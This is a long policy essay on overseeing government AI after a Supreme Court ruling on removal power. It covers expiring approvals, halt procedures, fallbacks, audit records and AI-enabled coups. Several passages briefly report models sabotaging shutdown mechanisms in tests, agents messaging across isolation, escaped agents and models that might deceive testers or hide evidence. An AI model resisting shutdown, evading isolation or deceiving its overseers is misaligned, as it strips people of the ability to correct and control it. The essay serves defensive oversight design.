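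Binding power is useful even when the overseer has no protection from dismissal. The President can dismiss the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at will, yet the agency closed the Army's germ laboratory. Reversing that decision would have required the President to intervene openly on behalf of a laboratory that had just breached containment. Overseers are easiest to dismiss when nobody notices, and the remaining safeguards mostly work by making dismissal slower or more conspicuous.

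### Choosing and paying the members

Senate confirmation gives the Senate a say over who joins a board. A President who expects a difficult hearing may choose a more credible nominee. But the Senate can't keep a good member in office, and it can't make the President nominate anyone, as the nuclear safety board's empty seats show.

Congress can also require members to be experts, as it does for the nuclear safety board. This rules out some unsuitable nominees, but a President who fires one expert can often find another who agrees with him. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, recalled how William Humphrey, whose firing led to the 1935 case, got onto the FTC. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and connections to a lumber industry that the commission had investigated. The problem could be worse in AI, because many of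 the people who best understand advanced models have worked for the companies that sell them to the government. A ban on financial ties would exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates, but a weak rule would let suppliers' allies judge the suppliers' products.

A party limit is meant to ensure that at least one board member has no loyalty to the President, but a rule that no more than three of five members may come from one party does not require anyone to fill the other two seats. Sotomayor pointed to the FTC, which had only two members left, both Republicans, when the Court ruled. In her view, party limits and long terms had worked only because the President could not fire the members.

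Guaranteed funding would protect an AI board's staff and testing equipment from an administration that wanted to weaken the board quietly by cutting its budget. The White House used this tactic when it stopped funding the inspectors general's council. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget without Congress's approval, and Congress could similarly give an AI board several years of funding at once or charge operators a fee for each review. But whoever runs the board would control the money, so new members could spend it on work that never challenged the operator.

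### Voting rules and published reasons

*Slaughter* deals with who may dismiss officials, and it leaves Congress free to set many of the rules for how agencies decide. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority. If the President's party holds three of five seats and a decision needs four votes, at least one member from outside the party has to agree.

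Quorum and supermajority rules make it harder for a board to act, so their effect depends on what the board is voting to do. If a five-member board needs four votes to order a halt, two members who support the project can keep a dangerous model running, whereas if it needs four votes to let the model run, two doubters can keep it off. Congress often uses these rules to restrain agencies that regulate the public. An AI law that copied them without thought would protect the operator by making a halt harder to order.

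Congress can also require the President or a department head to publish reasons for rejecting a board's advice or dismissing a member. This takes the government little effort and gives journalists and lawmakers something to check. It does little to restrain an official who does not mind criticism, and for a classified system the public version might contain almost no information. Trump ignored a duty of this sort when he dismissed the inspectors general in January 2025.

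### An office under Congress

Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not impose them on the President. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), reads the opinion as leaving open whether a President can dismiss the heads of agencies in the legislative branch. An AI inspection office in that branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, could hire its own testers and report to both parties' leaders. The President would at least find it harder to fire its head.

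Even that is not certain. Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, although her office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay in her post while she challenges the dismissal, but it has not ruled on whether Trump had the power to fire her.

Two older cases limit what an office under Congress could do. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down a procedure that let a single chamber of Congress cancel a decision by the executive branch. Congress had written nearly 300 similar procedures into law over 50 years. Since *Chadha*, Congress has had to pass a bill through both chambers and send it to the President to overturn such a decision. It could not, for example, let the Senate Armed Services Committee halt a training run by a vote. If the President vetoed a bill to stop the run, the run could continue unless two-thirds of each chamber voted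 to override the veto.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) prevents Congress from giving one of its own officials the power to halt an AI system. A budget law let the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, determine spending cuts that the President then had to carry out. Because Congress could remove the comptroller general, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not help execute the law. A congressional AI inspector with the power to stop a system would almost certainly face the same objection.

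An office under Congress could find and describe a dangerous model but not halt it. Congress could make the findings more useful by requiring agencies to report a planned training run and then wait, say, 60 days before starting. That would give the inspectors time to test and Congress time to pass a law, but if Congress did nothing, the agency could start the run after the wait.

### Expiring approval

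All these arrangements have a weakness, because the AI system keeps running if the overseer stops working. Approval that expires would prevent this, since an operator without a renewal has to stop. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already need this kind of approval.

Congress could forbid any agency to train or run an AI model above a certain size without a current approval from a safety board. Suppose the board has five members and a quorum of three, and on March 1 it approves a model for 180 days. If the President dismisses three members in June, the remaining two lack a quorum and cannot renew the approval, so the operator has to stop when it expires on August 28.

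The table compares what would happen under three kinds of board.

| Event | Board that advises | Board that can order a halt | Board that must renew approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President dismisses three of five members | No formal advice; the model keeps running | No halt orders; the model keeps running | The model runs until August 28, then stops |
| The Senate confirms no replacements | The model keeps running | The model keeps running | The model stays off |
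| The Senate confirms members who support the project | Favorable advice | No halt orders | The board renews the approval |

Expiring approval does not depend on protecting members from removal, so it avoids the main problem that *Slaughter* created. The President may dismiss every member, but the dismissals do not create an approval. Congress would have to forbid temporary members, because otherwise the President could fill the empty seats without Senate confirmation.

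A President could still challenge the law. The Court has tolerated general procedural rules for ordinary regulation, but a rule that switches off a military system is far more intrusive. The challenge would probably be weakest for training runs at civilian laboratories, where Congress already decides what to fund, and strongest for weapons in use during a war.

An expiry date gives great power to anyone whose agreement is needed for renewal, and it can end a useful institution as easily as a dangerous one. The charter of the First Bank of the United States ended in 1811 because Congress did not renew it. In 1832 Congress voted to extend the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. He did not have to persuade Congress to abolish the bank, because its charter would run out anyway. Roberts partly blamed Jackson's campaign against the bank for the financial panics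 of the following decades.

### Filling, packing and exempting

If a model needed a board's periodic approval to keep running, a President who wanted it to run would have a strong reason to fill the board's empty seats. At the nuclear safety board, by contrast, vacancies do not hinder the Energy Department. But the Congressional Research Service notes that senators can deny an agency a quorum by refusing to confirm its members. Under an expiring approval, a hostile Senate could do this to shut down a safe and valuable system, or to extract a concession on something unrelated. Congress could allow one short automatic extension when the board lacks a quorum, much as the germ rules do for emergency exemptions. A longer or repeatable extension would again let a President leave seats empty while the model kept running.

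The President could also replace the board's skeptics with people who will renew everything. A supermajority rule would slow this down. If renewal needs four votes and the President's party may hold only three seats, firing both members from outside the party leaves too few votes to renew. The President would have to nominate at least one new outsider and win Senate confirmation. He could still pick someone who nominally belongs to the other party but agrees with him about AI. Requiring the board's staff to publish their own assessment of each model would at least reveal when the members had overruled them.

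Agencies may find it easiest to escape oversight through an exemption. An agency could call a deployed model a pilot, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did with its license plate tool, or split one large training run into two that each fall below the size limit. Congress would face pressure to exempt all military systems, which may be the most dangerous. A narrow emergency exemption would be easier to defend if, unlike the Homeland Security Department's AI waivers, it had to end after a few weeks and the agency had to report it to Congress.

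The length of an approval also matters. If the government had 40 large models and each needed renewal every 90 days, the board would face about 160 decisions a year, roughly three a week, and would probably start approving them in batches. But a one-year approval for a four-month training run would not expire until after the run had ended. The board could instead approve a run in stages, with each approval ending on a set date or after a set amount of computing, whichever came first.

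Finally, an agency might carry on after August 28. Congress could forbid spending on an unapproved model, which would make contractors worry about getting paid and officials worry about breaking the law. But the Justice Department, which would enforce that law, is also under the President. Expiring approval works best while a system still depends on many people who care whether their work is legal.

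### The case against an unelected veto

A board that can block a military AI system has a veto over part of the national defense, and nobody elected its members. Suppose an enemy's AI is breaking into American power grids and the Pentagon has a model that could stop it, but the model's approval expired yesterday and two board members want more tests. If the delay is a mistake, other people will suffer the consequences, and voters cannot remove the two members.

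This is close to the main argument for the ruling in *Slaughter*. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the decision, arguing that protected officials had been making policy "with no meaningful check on their power". Roberts added that such officials are rarely free of politics, because an agency the President cannot control tends to come under Congress's influence. Sotomayor replied that Presidents had always kept considerable influence over these agencies through the budget and the power to name their chairs. That reply is more convincing for an agency that regulates advertising than for one that could stop a weapon.

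The argument assumes that voters can punish a President who misuses the power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could undermine that assumption. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one leader, the leader would need far fewer willing supporters. An elected head of government could pose this danger, as could a general or the head of an AI company.

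An overseer offers little protection against a head of the executive who can dismiss them at will. Gorsuch raised a related worry in *Slaughter*. He agreed that officials with executive power must answer to the President, but warned that the President was now acquiring the agencies' legislative and judicial powers as well. He wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He was thinking of rules and prosecutions, not AI, and he wanted the courts to return those powers to Congress and the judiciary.

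The coup argument does not justify giving a board control over every military decision, but it is much stronger for a few decisions that can wait. A board that could veto individual strikes would slow down a legitimate government every day to guard against a rare catastrophe, and its members might abuse the veto. The law could instead require the board to approve a model before the armed forces first use it, after checking whom it obeys and whether it would refuse a plainly illegal order. Any later change to the model's instructions on these points would need a new approval. The Pentagon could then use an approved model in an emergency without asking again, but a President who wanted one that obeyed only him would have to get the board's consent or break the law openly.

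## How a halt would run, from alarm to restart

An expiring approval sets in advance the date when a model may have to stop, but an alarm can come at any hour, so the people on duty need to know who may stop the model and what happens next. Hastings-Woodhouse has published the fullest plan for this, in her design for a centralized American project to build artificial general intelligence. Her plan relies on a technical board with binding power, and after *Slaughter* Congress would find it hard to protect that board from dismissal. But a national laboratory could probably adopt much of the procedure without a new law.

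### What triggers a report

Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever it showed any listed dangerous capability. They would also report each time the project increased its effective compute by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Under those rules, a project that increased its effective compute 64-fold would run six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. She wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for a halt, so that leaders are warned while they still have time to think.

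Each report would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal audit team and the risk-monitoring team. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a report, as officials did with the legal advice on Robodebt.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a message system the government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the President. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once. In the system's first year, the time such intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. An AI version would also have to accept messages from contractors' staff.

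### Starting the halt

Any technical worker could start a halt immediately, a power that goes well beyond the stop-work rights laboratory staff have now. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

The worker would call a duty officer, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in the post and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could order a halt through the same officer, for example during a crisis with a country alarmed by the project's progress. The procedure is fast because it relies on one person, but it fails if that person is ill, unreachable or unwilling. Having a deputy on every shift would be an easy precaution.

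Within the hour, the worker would send a written justification to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to a senior executive official and the board within several more hours. The board has the final say.

OpenAI checks an alert before shutting a system down. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the procedure that the company reported to members of Congress in September. An automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify it. OpenAI eventually wants to shut systems down automatically in severe cases. The company has not said how long a shutdown takes once someone decides on it, so the time from alert to halt could exceed 30 minutes.

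Checking first avoids needless halts, but the model keeps running in the meantime. Stopping first seems better for a training run, where half an hour's delay does little damage, but it could be worse for a system that directs ambulances. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a California rule for oil refineries, where a sudden stop can be dangerous. Under this compromise, which followed a refinery fire in 2012, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

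### Why longer halts need more senior approval

One worker's suspicion can justify a short halt but not a long one. In an invented example, a halt costs $1 million an hour and averts $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The halt is worthwhile if it costs less than $10 billion multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. For a one-hour halt, the break-even probability is $1 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.01%. A 30-day halt lasts 720 hours and costs $720 million, which raises the break-even probability to 7.2%.

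| Length of halt | Cost | Worth it if the chance of harm is above | Who decides, roughly, in the Hastings-Woodhouse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1 million | 0.01% | Any technical worker |
| 6 hours | $6 million | 0.06% | Audit and risk-monitoring teams |
| 1 day | $24 million | 0.24% | The board |
| 7 days | $168 million | 1.68% | The board |
| 30 days | $720 million | 7.2% | The board |

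An engineer who sees a strange test result can reasonably think there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that something is badly wrong, but few engineers could show on their own that the chance of a catastrophe is above 7%. That would take more tests and more people, and the project can use the first hour to start the tests and bring people in.

The calculation assumes that a halt averts all of the harm. If a thief had already copied the model, stopping the original might avert only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even figures would rise to 0.1% and 72%. An hour's pause averts nothing if training then resumes unchanged, so the 0.01% figure holds only if an hour is long enough for somebody to recognize a real danger and extend the halt. If investigators would recognize it only half the time, the figure doubles to 0.02%.

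The cost may not be the same for every hour either. If each restart cost an extra $5 million, the break-even probability for a one-hour halt would rise sixfold, to 0.06%, while the figure for a 30-day halt would barely change. Cheap restarts therefore matter most for short halts. If stopping the system could itself kill people, those deaths would also count against halting it, and even one hour might be too long.

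The size of the harm matters just as much. If it were $1 trillion, the break-even figures would be 100 times lower. No dollar figure is credible for a threat to human survival, and a large enough figure would justify stopping almost any advanced project indefinitely. The calculation is more useful for comparing short halts with long ones than for deciding whether to build a model at all.

Applying it hour by hour also creates a problem. On the thirtieth day, the project has already spent the money for the first 29, and one more hour still costs only $1 million. A worker could renew the halt every hour on a 0.01% suspicion and run up a bill of $720 million that nobody had decided to pay. By then the tests may be finished, in which case another hour would reveal nothing. Someone senior has to ask what more time would achieve and what the whole halt will cost, which is probably the best reason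 for requiring higher approval as a halt goes on.

### What has to stop

Stopping a single training run is technically simple, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and most of the delay comes from getting permission. But stopping the run does nothing about copies of the model that are already in use. A full halt would have to cover:

- training jobs, including later training that adapts a finished model, and any scheduler that would restart them automatically
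- every running copy of the model, including copies on a contractor's or supplier's machines
- agents' credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let them act on other systems
- connections to outside networks, and channels through which agents communicate with each other
- tasks already in a queue, such as payments, messages or instructions to laboratory robots

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and finds that none is enough on its own. Stopping the model from producing new output does not cancel instructions it has already issued. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators will need. He adds a seventh place after the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through a shared software store.

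The order of the steps in a halt also matters. A chemical plant can explode if its operators simply switch it off, so they shut it down in planned steps. In one of the Genesis Mission's robotic laboratories, staff might block new instructions first, then make the equipment safe, and shut down the model last.

The model also must not be able to tamper with the controls. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after the researchers told them to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and in more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehavior. Still, telling a model to accept shutdown is not a sufficient safeguard. Agents can also be too obedient. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. The duty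 officer therefore needs a reliable way to confirm who is giving an order.

For now, the most dependable controls are at the data center. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged that restrictions there faced no technological obstacles, but that controls built into chips or software did not yet have working prototypes. At Oak Ridge, laboratory staff could carry out most of a halt themselves. For a model on a company's servers, the government would need the company's help. Perez wants a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds everyone whose help is needed.

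A halt can be partial. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act tells the Homeland Security Secretary to consider requiring milder controls, such as disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. OpenAI took partial measures in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

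A narrow halt disrupts less, so a smaller risk can justify it, but it requires precise controls. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals covered by the government's order.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the system has stopped. Under the bill, the company would report that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would verify this through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. In a government project, someone other than the duty officer who carried out the halt should do this check.

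### Keeping essential services running

An official will hesitate to order a halt if they know it will leave a hospital without a working records system. A fallback makes the decision easier by reducing the cost of the halt. If it cut the cost in the earlier example from $1 million to $200,000 an hour, a 30-day halt would be worthwhile when the chance of harm was above 1.44%, instead of 7.2%.

The fallback can provide less than the normal service. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service, such as enough capacity to assess urgent patients, authorize payments or supply water. A benefits office might keep enough trained caseworkers to handle urgent claims by hand. A military command that uses Maven would need analysts who can check targets without it, though more slowly. An earlier version of the model could also be the fallback, unless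 it has the same fault.

An agency needs to practise a halt as well as write a plan for it, because staff forget procedures and experienced people leave. It could switch its system off for an afternoon, with notice, and count how many cases its staff complete without it. Goryachev recommends running a real test to measure how many minutes pass between an alert and the agent stopping, and naming who may act outside office hours.

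An agency without a fallback would face serious disruption if it had to halt an AI system it relied on. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported much the same kind of disruption from a series of outages that November, which affected email, air travel and banking. Officials said the outages were unconnected, and none appears to have been a deliberate AI halt.

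Some harm is irreversible by the time anyone orders a halt. To give people time to step in, Perez suggests a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a benefits agency could wait several days before ending someone's payments. He would limit delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions when waiting is dangerous.

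### Deciding whether to restart

Training could resume after a halt only if the project's technical team presented a safety case to the board and a supermajority approved it. The case would include a plan for responding to any new danger that appeared once the model was in use. Even without an alarm, the board would hold a similar vote before the first stage of training, the later stages, the project's internal use of the model, and any expansion of the model's access to systems or data.

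The June 2026 halt gives a rough idea of how a restart can work. Perez describes how Anthropic trained a filter to block the method the government had identified for bypassing its safeguards. The government validated the fix, and access returned in stages, the last of them 19 days after the order. No law required any of these steps. The problem was relatively easy to resolve because the government was concerned about one known flaw. If a halt were ordered because a model might be deceiving its testers, a good test result would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe, since the deception itself could have produced it.

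Perez proposes emergency powers over the companies that provide computing and connections for AI agents. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that the company has met them. The same requirements would suit a government project.

He also wants such orders to expire after a short time unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. An expiry date protects a company if the agency forgets about it, but a government operator could wait for a halt to run out. One solution would be to let the first hour's halt lapse unless the audit or risk-monitoring team extends it. Once the board has taken up the case, the model could restart only after a vote.

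### Records for judging an alarm

The board cannot judge an alarm from the operator's summary alone. At a minimum, it would need:

- logs of what the model and its agents did, which systems they reached and who changed their settings or permissions
- complete test results, including failed and abandoned tests, with the methods used and the number of attempts
- reports of earlier incidents and alarms, and how staff resolved them
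- records of computing use, showing which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long
- a list of every copy of the model's weights and everyone with access to them

Computing records can reveal work that nobody reported. A run approved for 10,000 chips for 30 days should use 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records show 9 million, the operator has to explain the other 1.8 million. Inspectors could not detect the excess later by looking at the machines, so the system has to record its computing use as it happens. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while a forbidden computation leaves no comparable physical trace.

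The operator should not be the only one with these records. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has spent much of 2026 asking for documents that the Energy Department decided the board should not see. An AI project could avoid some of these disputes by automatically copying its logs and test results to the overseer. The copies should also be stored where the model cannot change them. Anthropic's safety policy, which Perez quotes, warns that future AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be able to obscure the evidence.

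After the recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and a better view of the models that developers use internally. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports but give companies 15 days to submit them, which is too slow for an emergency.

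The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. The bill's sponsors might reply that the breach would still count, because agents that had escaped onto the internet were no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. A government project should not rely on that argument, because its most dangerous models may spend most of their time in testing. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

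### False alarms and missed alarms

If workers stop a model whenever they see a 0.01% chance of disaster, about 9,999 of every 10,000 halts will be false alarms. At $1 million each, 10,000 one-hour halts cost $10 billion, equal to the harm that the one justified halt averts. A design that works as intended should therefore produce a high rate of false alarms. Three one-hour halts a week would cost $156 million a year and use less than 2% of training time.

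The more serious problem is that people get tired of alarms. Managers may stop reading the justifications carefully, or start to resent the workers who write them. The audit team could look for alarms with a common cause, such as a faulty test, and fix it without discouraging people from reporting.

Missed alarms are probably the bigger problem. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a halt that prevents all harm is unlikely to enter a database of harms. But people also fail to stop in fields with clear rules. Pilots are required to break off an unstable landing approach, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

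Training and publicity may make people more likely to use an emergency stop. In February 2026 a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area subway station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the emergency button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, but regular drills would be a cheap way to get laboratory staff used to stopping a model.

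### Sabotage

A worker who can stop a training run could also use that power to harm the project. Requiring senior approval to extend a halt past an hour limits the damage from each one, but the worker could call another the next day. The project could require a colleague's agreement before the same person halts a run again on the same grounds. Banning that person from calling halts would be riskier, because they may later find a real problem even if their earlier alarms were mistaken.

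If staff could only request a halt, a saboteur would have less power. Whether this limit is safe depends on how quickly a dangerous model could get out of control. Hastings-Woodhouse says researchers disagree about this, and some think an AI could improve itself dramatically within hours or even minutes. If they are right, a request might still be under review when it became too late to act. She considers it most cautious to give all staff the authority to halt the system immediately.

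Outsiders might attack the shutdown system itself. Perez describes malware that investigators found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. If an attacker disabled an AI project's emergency controls, staff might not notice until they needed them, which is another reason to test the controls regularly.

### Rivalry with other states

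The worry that a halt would help China in a race with the United States to build advanced AI is exaggerated for short halts. If the American project were six months ahead, a one-day pause would use up about half a percent of its lead. A 30-day pause would use up a sixth of it, and if the lead were only three weeks, the pause would eliminate it. Decisions about long halts should also account for the possible harm from falling behind.

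That requires an honest estimate of the rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. She would give the job of tracking rivals to a body separate from the teams building the model, so that nobody could exaggerate a threat to justify going faster.

She thinks that if the board expected a long halt, the government should tell China that it had paused, ideally show verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and seek a treaty. Chinese leaders might then decide that their own project carried the same danger, but they might also suspect a trick or see a chance to catch up. The evidence could also be dangerous to share if it showed how to produce the capability. She leaves these diplomatic choices to others, because she limits the board as far as possible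 to judging technical safety.

A treaty would need verification. Barnett and colleagues found that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centers without new technology, but that chips could not yet reliably report their own location. They want governments to start tracking AI hardware soon, because tracking it will only get harder. If governments wait until a crisis, the United States may have to decide whether to stay paused without knowing whether China has paused too.

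### A board without agreed standards

The board's decisions would depend heavily on who sat on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who had were likely to see the risk differently. A board of general AI researchers might therefore restart a model that a board of safety specialists would keep off. She favors people who understand catastrophic risks specifically, including staff from independent testing groups and experts in testing defense technology. Critics could fairly object that this selects for people who already worry about such risks, but the board's job is to judge those risks, and never having studied them does not make someone neutral.

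She also wants the project to decide in advance which capabilities would require a halt, and to develop tests of whole dangerous tasks, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon from start to finish. Many existing tests cover only small parts of such a task. If researchers could not develop reliable tests in time, she thinks that alone should be reason to pause further progress.

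Requiring a convincing safety case could stop a project for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to calculate a similar figure for an advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it may be possible to build such models before it is possible to make convincing safety cases for them, and concludes that pauses are likely. An opponent could call the requirement a ban in effect. A board under pressure from the President might well accept a weak safety case rather than prolong the halt.

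The board could reduce that pressure by allowing a limited restart when the evidence is incomplete, for example in an isolated environment with no access to outside tools. Researchers could then gather the missing evidence, though the model might still be unsafe.

Members can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the size of the risk. Suppose one member thinks the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1% and another thinks it is 20%. With the earlier figures, a one-day halt is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.24%, so both should support it, but only the second should support a 30-day halt. They could stop the model for a day and run the test most likely to change one of their minds.
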